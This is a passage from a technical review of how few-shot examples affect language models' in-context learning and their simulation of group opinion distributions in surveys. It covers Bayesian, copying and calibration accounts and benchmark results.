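| 4 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 16 | 1.06 | 74% |
| 64 | 5.06 | 99% |

The probability crosses 50% where the evidence cancels the prior, at

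$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

which is about 8.7 here. Without the discount, three examples would be enough. With it, weak evidence becomes expensive, and halving *g* raises the crossing point from about 9 examples to about 35.

To turn the curve's probabilities into survey answers, suppose 70% of the target group would say yes to a new question, compared with 20% of other writers. With no examples, the model says yes with a probability of about 23%. After 16 examples, the probability of the target group's pattern is 0.74, so the probability of a yes is 0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 57%. More examples move this figure closer to 70% but not past it. In theory, then, examples should lead a model to reproduce the group's split rather than give the majority answer every time.

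Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, after showing it up to 128 examples with "Yes" or "No" answers that fitted one personality trait. They also adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which adds another term to the formula. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98 across the five main sets of questions. It was 0.87 for harmless traits that the model readily shows anyway, such as an interest in science or music.

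Another test used sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, so that the model had to go by the examples instead of the usual meaning of the words. The correlation was 0.96, though the model needed many more examples than for the traits.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four parameters to each set of questions, and the held-out data came from other strengths of the internal adjustment, not from new traits or longer prompts. The curve therefore has about the right shape, but it can't be used to predict how many examples a new group will need. They also fitted averages over many random sets of examples, whereas a user's prompt contains only one set.

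The formula allows only two possibilities, the target pattern and everything else. Even the test with three labels measured only whether the model followed the swap. Public opinion in a country hardly follows a single pattern. Most of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The formula fitted the largest model, with 70 billion, just as well, but that model began to match a trait after only a few examples.

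### Is it really Bayesian?

An earlier paper, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), suggested that models may pick the single most probable pattern instead of averaging. GPT-3.5 was asked whether a random process had produced a sequence of coin flips, and its answer switched sharply from random to non-random as a repeating sequence got longer. In the worked case above, a model that picks one pattern would ignore the target group through eight examples and follow it completely from the ninth. This would matter a lot for opinions, because the answers would reflect one group at a time instead of a blend of groups.

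But a model that averages would also switch sharply. Each further flip that fits a repeating pattern doubles the odds against a fair coin, so the probability such a model gives the pattern would go from 5% to over 95% within nine flips.

Models fail another test of Bayesian reasoning, at least at first. Suppose a model answers the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Its probabilities may change within a single run, but their average over many runs should stay where it started, because the model's own answers add no outside information. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*From Drift to Coherence*, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense multiple-choice questions. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers started the prompt with five separately sampled answers from the same model,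 most of the drift disappeared. The first few answers in a prompt can therefore shift a model's probabilities for reasons that have little to do with their value as evidence.

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) object in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* that Bayesian accounts explain how to weigh candidate patterns but not where the candidates come from. This is a gap because any four words have endless things in common. The researchers propose that a model averages its representations of the examples and then amplifies the features that usually matter when words belong together. Given a list of four birds, the model would give more weight to being a bird than to having a vowel as the second letter.

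In base models of up to 7 billion parameters, one fixed rule of this kind predicted the internal effect of new lists with over 80% of the achievable accuracy in most layers. The achievable accuracy was limited because much of the effect depended on word order. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found a similar sequence of steps in Gemma-2 2B, where lower layers represent each example in the context of earlier ones and higher layers combine these representations into information about the task. Neither result necessarily conflicts with the Bayesian formula, which describes the outcome of the calculation but not its steps. But they suggest that the model never runs through a list of possible groups.

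### Copying recent patterns

Perhaps the model simply repeats what came earlier in the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced such repetition to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and make whatever followed them more likely. If "bird" came after "apple" once, it becomes more likely the next time "apple" appears. In a survey prompt, this copying would favour whichever letter most often followed "Answer:", regardless of the question.

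Much of the argument in 2026 concerned a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. The task places sixteen unrelated words on a four-by-four grid that the prompt never shows. The prompt lists the words along a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, and the model has to continue it. After about 1,000 words, Llama-3.1-8B puts about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours, and its internal representations of the words form a visible grid. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model had inferred the grid and was using it.

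Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying is enough. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so repeating any earlier step gives a valid answer. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads, out of 1,024 heads of all kinds, cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 0.30, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Guessing among the sixteen words would score about 0.2, so the model still did better than chance without those heads, possibly because weaker copying heads remained.

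The internal grid may be a by-product of mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Arditi started with random vectors, and a grid appeared after one round of mixing. But this doesn't explain why the grid forms so late in a real model, whose previous-token heads are active from the start.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the by-product view. The prompt showed a walk, then examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, which the model had to apply to a new word. Open-weight models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, even though their internal representations matched the grid's layout. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75%, so they could learn the rule but made poor use of their internal map of the grid.

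Other results are harder to explain by copying. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned four words to each place on a hidden grid and showed one of them at random on each visit. They left certain valid word pairs out of the prompt. Gemma-2-27B still favoured these pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs it had seen. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but looser copying might, because the four words at each place had related meanings. A model could reuse what followed one animal when another animal appears.

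The same experiments included ordinary few-shot tasks, such as matching countries with capitals, which produced different patterns inside the model than the grids did. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several mechanisms and use different ones for different prompts. Findings from walks on a grid may therefore not explain how survey examples work.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also argue for a mixture. They combined walks on a grid with walks on a ring and fitted a curve with the same log-odds form as above. The fit gave the grid a lower prior than the ring, as expected if models favour simpler structures, though in one condition a parameter reached the limit of its allowed range. They then copied the model's internal state from the end of a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other. In late layers, this transferred almost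 all of the preference for the first graph, including for steps that the second prompt had never shown.

This is weaker evidence for inference than it seems. The first prompt was 1,400 words long and almost certainly included every step on its own graph, so the transplanted state could have carried predictions that the model had made by copying.

### What would tell them apart

A test can distinguish copying from inference only if the two give different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built such a test from made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending "-or" and "many" adds "-nak". The question is "big many wug", and the closest example is "big one zud", which becomes "zud-or-um". Copying the ending of that example gives "wug-or-um", while combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak".

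Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the combined one, and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, combined. Models can also change during training. In OLMo-2-7B, the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. There may therefore be no general answer to whether models copy. However, the test measures whether a model can apply definitions stated in the prompt, which is easier than inferring an unstated pattern from a group's answers.

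Changing how a model is trained tests more directly whether it needs copying to learn from examples. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they excluded every token that copying could predict, nearly a third of the total, from the training signal. That model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Yet it still learned from examples to name capitals and translate words, and began to do so at about the same point in training. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the two models differed by a statistically significant amount on 28 tasks, and the model trained without copying did better on 26 of them. This is the best evidence that copying isn't the whole explanation, although all of these tasks have right answers.

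For opinions, a comparable test would use examples in which a group mostly agrees, followed by a question on which the same group is known to disagree. A model that copies the examples would answer "agree", while a model that infers the group's views from them would answer "disagree". The trait questions used by Bigelow and colleagues partly separate these explanations, since half call for "Yes" and half for "No", and a model that repeated the most common answer would be right only half the time. With enough examples, the models matched the trait almost every time on the main sets. But the statements for one trait resemble each other, so a model could still do well by copying the answer to the most similar one. To rule that out, the new question would have to be about a subject that none of the examples cover.

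## Which features of the examples matter, and which mislead?

Suppose a few-shot prompt includes the line "Shops should close on Sundays: agree", taken from a survey of farmers. The line shows the model a format (a statement, a colon, one word), a possible answer ("agree"), a subject (rules for shops) and the pairing of this statement with the farmers' answer. Only the pairing carries information about farmers' opinions. If the other parts account for most of the examples' effect, made-up answers would steer a model almost as well as real ones.

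In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested which features of the examples matter by changing one at a time. They tested six models, from a small GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 26 sets of questions with right answers, such as whether a tweet is hateful. Prompts normally contained 16 examples. The models answered by either a direct method, which predicts the answer (the label) from the text, or a channel method, which predicts the text from each possible label and picks the label that makes the text most likely.

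| Part of the example | Change | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Random choice among the task's labels | 0–5 points |
| Subject matter | Sentences from unrelated sources | 3–16 points in most set-ups |
| Possible answers | Random English words as labels | 5–16 points (direct), 0–2 (channel) |
| Format | Texts without labels, or labels without texts | Roughly the whole benefit of the examples |

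Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models must therefore have learned in training that a glowing review goes with the word "positive". Min and colleagues took this as support for Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples locate a task the model already knows. But they disagreed that this makes examples unnecessary, because they considered examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to specify a task.

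### Random labels and flipped labels

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hide large differences. On one hate speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. For each of 17 datasets, they fitted a line relating accuracy to the share of correct labels. With the direct method, the average slope was 0.309, so making every label wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Individual slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

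The slope was lowest on tasks that the models could hardly do. Labels can't make much difference on those tasks, so including them in an average makes labels look less important than they are. The channel method also lowered the slope, and Min and colleagues had used it for some of their main results.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels instead of randomising them, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and vice versa. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that always followed the flipped labels would have scored 9.7%. Small models barely changed their answers, and the accuracy of even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing.

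These three results conflict less than they seem to. In a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so they give no consistent evidence for a different pairing of labels and meanings, and the model falls back on its training. Flipped labels do give consistent evidence. On the evidence account, each one raises the initially very low odds that "positive" now means negative. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) adds that the gap between true and random labels grows with model size, and that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters.

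There is no strict size threshold for following flipped labels, though. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters eight film reviews with flipped labels. It scored 47.4%, compared with 92.5% with correctly labeled examples, so it neither ignored the flip nor followed it reliably. Bigelow and colleagues got a model of the same size to follow swapped labels by showing it many more examples. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion parameters can pick up flipped labels on some tasks.

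Examples affect a model's answers partly because the model copies their labels. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-J 40 examples with consistently wrong labels, and its average accuracy on 14 tasks was 28 points lower than with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points. Switching off the layers after the sixteenth raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The model apparently reached a better answer partway through its layers, then replaced it with a label copied from similar examples.

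### Opinions have no correct label

The wording of a film review largely determines the right label, since "subpar acting" is negative whichever labels the examples use. The statement about Sunday closing doesn't indicate what farmers think, so the model has only their earlier answers and whatever it already associates with farmers. Tolerance of random labels, though useful for sorting reviews, would therefore be a problem for steering. A model that ignored which answer went with which statement would give its default opinions in the right format, and the prompt would seem to have worked.

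In a survey, the closest equivalent to a flipped label is an answer that goes against the model's default. Wei and colleagues found that with flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never did clearly worse than guessing. Training a model as an assistant may therefore make it harder to steer toward a group with unusual views. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, though, because many people in the training text hold opinions that differ from the model's default, while hardly anyone uses "positive" to mean negative.

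Stronger models can also rely heavily on prior assumptions. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o to write rules for tasks such as telling funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones. Its best rules classified an average of 68.6% of new cases correctly, whether the prompt included 30 examples or none. A model given a group's answers might likewise keep using its general idea of the group.

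A model's default, or prior, does not necessarily favour the majority. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) found that, in its subjective tasks, people whose labels were closer to the majority's tended to have labels further from the models' priors.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Examples can also change answers for reasons unrelated to their content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small GPT-3 model a negative film review followed by a positive one, and it classified new reviews with 88.5% accuracy. Reversing the two examples lowered accuracy to 51.3%. With four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order.

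The first cause was a preference for whichever answer was most frequent in the prompt. On factual questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, when only 24.7% should have. This also explains why a single example often did worse than none in classification: the model kept repeating its label. (In translation, the example's content leaked instead.)

GPT-3 also favoured the answer in the last example, and this could outweigh the first bias. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

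The third bias was toward words that are common in training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". In a survey, a model might similarly favor "agree" over a rarer phrase such as "neither agree nor disagree".

### Correcting the probabilities with a blank question

Zhao and colleagues noticed that these biases mostly shift all of a prompt's answers in the same direction. They measured the shift with a question that has no content and then removed it, a procedure they called contextual calibration:

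1. Keep the examples, but put "N/A" where the new question would go.
2. Record the token probabilities of the answers. With one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "negative".
3. Ask the real question with the same examples. Suppose the model gives "positive" 58% and "negative" 42%.
4. Divide each probability by its value for the blank question. This gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative".
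5. Pick the larger number. To get percentages again, divide both numbers by their sum, which gives 46% and 54%.

The answer has changed from "positive" to "negative". In general,

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / b_i}{\sum_j p_j / b_j}$$

where *p* is the model's probability for an answer, *b* is its probability for the same answer to the blank question, and *q* is the corrected probability. Zhao and colleagues averaged *b* over three blank inputs. With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, which it already classified well, the gain was less than a point.

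*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to labels of several words by also adjusting for their length. This matters for surveys, where answer options often differ in length, such as "agree" and "strongly disagree".

Calibration has a serious problem with opinions because it assumes that the answers to a blank question should be evenly split. Suppose 70% of a group agrees with most statements in a survey, and the model has correctly learned this from the examples. It might then answer 70/30 both to a new statement and to "N/A". If 70/30 matched the group's view of the new statement exactly, calibration would change the answer to 50/50, a total variation distance of 0.2 from the group. Similarly, Yoo and colleagues found that on classification datasets with unequal label frequencies, examples in their natural proportions gave better accuracy than balanced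 ones.

### Number, order and selection in newer models

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four. The table gives macro-F1 scores for answers without step-by-step reasoning. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that counts every label equally.

| Task | GPT-5, none | GPT-5, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.9 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
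| Question types | 92.6 | 93.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Film reviews | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| Irony | 85.9 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 60.7 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 42.3 |

GPT-5 gained a point or less on every task. When it reasoned step by step, its gains on irony and sarcasm rose to about three points. Stronger models may gain even less on such tasks, but examples could still be useful for opinions, because GPT-5 has already learned what irony is but may not have learned what a particular group thinks.

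More examples don't always help. *Delta-KNN* (2025), a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, found that most ways of choosing a single example made accuracy much worse than no example, probably because the model saw only one label. Performance was best at four examples and then levelled off. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that on reasoning tasks, even carefully selected examples mainly helped models produce the expected output format.

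Order still matters, though much less than in the worst cases of 2021. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on GPT-5-nano and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Reordering the same examples gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points in accuracy, and replacing them gave 2.3. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about six points apart. For GPT-5-nano, the order of the examples mattered slightly more than which examples were used.

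Li and colleagues found a good order for the examples by trying up to 128 orders on a few hundred questions with known answers. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another. In surveys, accuracy may also understate the effect of order, since two orders can be equally accurate while one produces more "yes" answers and the other more "no" answers.

*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to opinion questions. It used posts that several people had rated for whether they were hateful, offensive or abusive, often disagreeing, and compared the models' answer distributions with the raters'. Using the posts raters disagreed on most as examples gave inconsistent results, perhaps because those posts were too ambiguous. Choosing similar posts first and then the most disputed among them worked better. The order of examples had little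 effect, but each prompt contained only one example per label, so there was little to reorder. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The bias toward frequent answers has weakened in some models but hasn't disappeared. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a family of open multilingual models with unbalanced sets of four film reviews. Larger and instruction-tuned versions depended less on the most frequent label. In *BiasICL* (2025), however, models that read both images and text diagnosed disease more often as the share of positive examples rose, and the relationship was nearly linear.

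Overall accuracy can look acceptable even when a model fails completely on one group. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell "sensing" learners, who prefer concrete facts, from "intuitive" ones. With examples in the prompt, it recognised 112 of 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly lower than if it had answered "sensing" every time.

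### How unbalanced examples imitate a consensus

Suppose a user shows a model eight statements from the farmers' survey, seven of them with the answer "agree", and then asks about a new statement. The model gives "agree" a probability of 85%. If it also gives "agree" 80% when the new statement is "N/A", most of the apparent agreement among farmers does not depend on the statement. Calibration would lower the 85% to 59%.

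Neither number is necessarily right. Farmers may agree with most statements of this kind, in which case part of the 80% reflects their views. The blank question can't separate this from the model's tendency to repeat "agree". Rewording some statements so that the same opinion is expressed by answering "disagree" would help, because it balances the two answers without changing anyone's views.

If a model responded nearly linearly to the mix of answers in the examples, as in *BiasICL*, a prompt with 70% "agree" answers would produce about 70% "agree" answers to new questions. Users could easily mistake this for the group's distribution, when it would actually reflect which questions they chose for the prompt.

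Examples can also be unbalanced because they show only the majority's answers. Suppose farmers split 55/45 on each of ten statements, and the prompt gives the majority's answer to each. Every example is accurate, but the prompt leaves out all the minority answers. If answers to different statements were independent, only about one farmer in 400 would agree with the majority on all ten. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true number would probably be higher, but the prompt could still describe a farmer whom few others resemble.

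## Do a group's past answers steer better than the group's name?

A user who wants to know what Jordanians think about a new question can name Jordan in the prompt, show the model how Jordanians answered earlier questions, or do both. The main comparison is a benchmark by Meister and colleagues. Adding a group's past answers to its name usually brought models' answers closer to the group's than the name alone did. The improvement ranged from almost nothing to a lot, and in experiments with other kinds of examples, the match sometimes got worse.

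The benchmark uses three datasets:

- OpinionQA contributes 100 contentious questions from Pew's American surveys. The groups are Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- GlobalOpinionQA contributes 100 questions on which countries strongly disagree. For example, 95% of Pakistanis called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 6% of Japanese.
- NYT Book Opinions covers 235 books. Meister and colleagues asked 346 people to read summaries of 26 books each and rate how likely they were to read them. The groups are Democrats, Republicans, men and women, and the aim was to test steering on tastes that have only a loose connection with politics.

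The persona prompt gave only the group's name, as in "simulate an answer from a group of Democrats". The few-shot prompt kept the name and added five similar questions, each with the group's true answer distribution. The benchmark therefore doesn't test past answers on their own.

One sample task asks how young Americans expect driverless vehicles to affect the number of people killed or injured in traffic. The examples show that 69% of young Americans had heard a lot about such vehicles, 65% expected much less traffic in major cities, and 78% expected many drivers to lose their jobs. None of these figures answers the question, but they suggest that the group takes the technology seriously.

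Some of the gain could come from the format of the examples alone. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) controls for this by including five examples from a random group in the persona prompt to show the format. Its few-shot prompt replaces them with the target group's own answers.

### Stating a distribution and acting it out

Meister and colleagues got answer distributions from the models in three ways: token probabilities, percentages the models wrote out, and a sequence of 30 answer letters the models wrote as if 30 members of the group were answering.

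They first tried all three methods on a biased coin. The prompt stated the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so any error had to come from how the model expressed the answer. The token probabilities were far from the stated ones, while the written percentages and the sequences of 30 flips came much closer. The token probabilities may have been off because "heads" is the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a model that always makes the best guess will put nearly all its probability on heads.

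The same thing happened with survey questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of steering.

| Model | Percentages | 30 letters | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
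| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, scores 0.363. GPT-4 does much better than that when it writes percentages and much worse when it is scored on token probabilities, even though the questions are the same and the prompts differ only in the form of the answer. This difference is much larger than any effect of examples in the benchmark.

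Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and measure it as a percentage:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{distance from 30 letters}}{\text{distance from percentages}} - 1$$

The gap is 21% for GPT-4 (0.278 / 0.229 − 1) and 44% for Claude Opus. Some of it is sampling noise, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. The recommended approach is to ask for percentages and, if a project needs individual simulated respondents, to draw them from those percentages with a separate random number generator.

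Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities reduced its distance from 0.550 to 0.273. But Meister and colleagues chose the amount of flattening using the true survey answers, which a user with a new question doesn't have. The same method barely helped Llama 3 70B.

There is other evidence that asking for a distribution works better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports errors of 0.011 to 0.023 when models stated a group's distribution, against 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. This is also a reason to doubt some older results on persona prompts. Santurkar and colleagues found that describing a group helped only a little, but they used token probabilities, so they may have underestimated the effect of naming a group.

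### What the examples added

The results differ widely between datasets, which the averages above don't show. The next table covers the four stronger models, all writing percentages. Each cell gives the distance with the group's name alone, then with the name and five examples.

| Model | US opinion | Countries | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.238 / 0.146 | 0.275 / 0.208 | 0.285 / 0.207 |
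| GPT-4 | 0.181 / 0.179 | 0.319 / 0.237 | 0.248 / 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 / 0.211 | 0.327 / 0.234 | 0.257 / 0.208 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.222 / 0.200 | 0.333 / 0.252 | 0.297 / 0.221 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |

Examples reduced the distance in all twelve cases, and the average reduction was largest for countries, at about 0.08. For GPT-4 on US opinion, the reduction was only 0.002. Naming the group had already cut the distance there from 0.400 to 0.181. American pollsters and journalists often write about how Democrats and Republicans differ, so five more survey results presumably added little information.

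On books, naming the group made all four models less accurate than naming no group. Claude Opus's error rose from 0.210 to 0.285, much worse than a uniform guess, and the examples brought it back to 0.207. The examples mostly made up for the harm from naming the group, and even then the models were only slightly better than a uniform guess. Some error is unavoidable because each group's distribution for a book rests on about 18 ratings. By the same arithmetic that gives 0.115 for 30 draws, even a perfect forecast of the group's tastes would miss by roughly 0.15.

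The damage came at least partly from a stereotype, apparently that Democrats are keen readers. When told to answer as Democrats, the models gave an average of 13% to "very unlikely to read" and 25% to "very likely". Real Democrats chose these answers 33% and 12% of the time. The simulated answers moved much closer to the real ones when the prompt included examples, which showed how many books real Democrats had no interest in.

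Meister and colleagues also recruited people to do the same task on the US opinion and book questions. The participants' average distance was 0.250, between GPT-4's 0.204 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.259. Like the models, they exaggerated how much Democrats read, though to a lesser degree, and they improved when they saw examples. Belonging to the group made no significant difference to how well they guessed its answers.

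Meister and colleagues point out that beating these guessers is a weak test. People are known to misjudge what the other party thinks, and no one would publish a poll based on some people's guesses about what others would say.

### How much of the gain is copying?

Surveys often contain near-duplicate questions. Suppose a group splits 70/30 on one question and 68/32 on a reworded version of it. A program that copies the first distribution as its answer to the second is off by only 0.02. This error is far smaller than that of any model in the tables, yet copying requires no understanding of the group.

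Meister and colleagues saw this problem and tried to make copying less effective. For each question, they found the ten most similar ones by comparing numerical representations of the texts, then kept the five with the most distinct answer distributions. This was sensible, but their leaderboards don't include a program that simply copies, so it is unclear how much of the 0.08 gain on countries such a program would have achieved.

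*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) includes a baseline that finds the most similar question and country in the training data and returns that distribution unchanged. Asking a model directly for a distribution worked better. However, the model had no examples in its prompt, so this only shows that its general knowledge beat copying. A model given similar questions in its prompt might still copy their answers.

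I would look for the closest test that puts past answers in the prompt, compares the model with a copying program, and asks new questions that the model can't have seen.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this question. The researchers built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each from one real person's profile and answers to a 2025 survey of 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions for the 2026 survey, and the researchers registered its predictions before anyone collected the real answers.

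The model was compared with a program that reused the results of the 2025 question with the most similar wording. The figures are rank correlations with the real 2026 answers, where 1 means a perfect ordering of the questions and 0 means no relation.

| What was ranked | GPT-4.1 | Most similar 2025 question |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.21 |
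| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Copying can't account for the model's ranking of average answers. But the copying program was better than the model at predicting both which questions would divide people and the difference between conservatives and liberals. That difference was so small on these local questions, though, that two random halves of the real respondents agreed on its ranking at only 0.35.

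The program was also crude. It matched wording without regard to meaning, so it used a question about attending religious services to predict how often people take the bus. A better copier would surely score above 0.22. GPT-4.1 also copied when the 2025 survey contained the same question. One of the 22 questions asked whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, and every simulated resident repeated its 2025 answer. The prediction was 64%, but the real figure in 2026 was 37.5%.

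Bafna and colleagues used individuals' answers, whereas Meister and colleagues used group percentages, which are easier to copy because they already have the form of the answer. Training doesn't necessarily stop models from copying. According to *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025), models fine-tuned on survey data by the usual methods mostly stay close to the plain distribution of their training answers.

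### Examples that didn't help

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, also compared giving models a group's name alone with adding the group's answers to the five most similar questions. On OpinionQA, adding these examples increased Llama-3-70B's Wasserstein distance from 0.138 to 0.166, compared with 0.178 for a uniform guess. Three smaller models also did worse with examples. On questions from the General Social Survey, another American survey, examples helped two of the four models and hurt the other two.

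Two features of the set-up probably made the examples less effective. The examples came from different rounds of the Pew surveys, which cover different topics, so the "most similar" question may not have been very similar. The models also had to write out percentages when they saw examples, whereas Suh and colleagues read the models' token probabilities when the prompt gave only the group's name. Writing percentages is hard for small, older models. In Meister and colleagues' trials, Llama-2-7B produced a usable distribution only 52% of the time. This difficulty is a less convincing explanation for Llama-3-70B's results.

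How the prompt named the group mattered more than whether it included examples. The distance of 0.138 came from a prompt that presented group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, which is a little like a worked example. When the prompt instead instructed Llama-3-70B to answer as if it belonged to the group, the distance was 0.209, worse than with examples. If only this second wording had been tested, examples would have appeared to help.

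Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested examples on a different kind of group, the people who label data. The model had to predict what share of them would, for example, call a post hateful or prefer one chatbot response to another. Every prompt included the labelling guidelines, and half also included five hand-picked examples, balanced to avoid pushing the answer in one direction. For hate speech, the shares in the examples were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

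There were 75 comparisons, from five model sizes, three ways of reasoning and five datasets. Examples brought the predicted shares closer to the real ones in 31 of them, so on balance they did harm. The datasets differed sharply:

| Dataset | Comparisons in which examples helped |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 12 of 15 |
| Positive emotions | 9 of 15 |
| Negative emotions | 8 of 15 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 2 of 15 |
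| Preferred chatbot response | 0 of 15 |

Ni and colleagues say they can't explain this pattern. One guess is that a few hate speech examples show how strict the labellers are, and the same strictness applies to the next post. But which of two chatbot responses people prefer depends on those two responses, and five other pairs are little help in predicting it. The model also saw the same five examples with every item, whereas Muscato and colleagues got better results by choosing examples that resembled the post being labelled.

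The results contradict the benchmark less directly than they might seem to. The labellers weren't a group with a name and a reputation, so the examples had no stereotype to correct.

### A regression on the same five examples

A user who has a group's answers to five questions can also keep them out of the prompt. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used them to correct the model's output afterwards:

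1. Ask the model for its distribution on questions with known human answers.
2. Pair the model's share for each option with the human share. A question with four options gives four pairs.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human share from the model's share.
4. Apply it to the model's answer to a new question, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

If the fitted line is 0.15 plus 0.4 times the model's share, a prediction of 70/20/10/0 percent becomes 43/23/19/15. The order of the options stays the same, but the distribution is much flatter.

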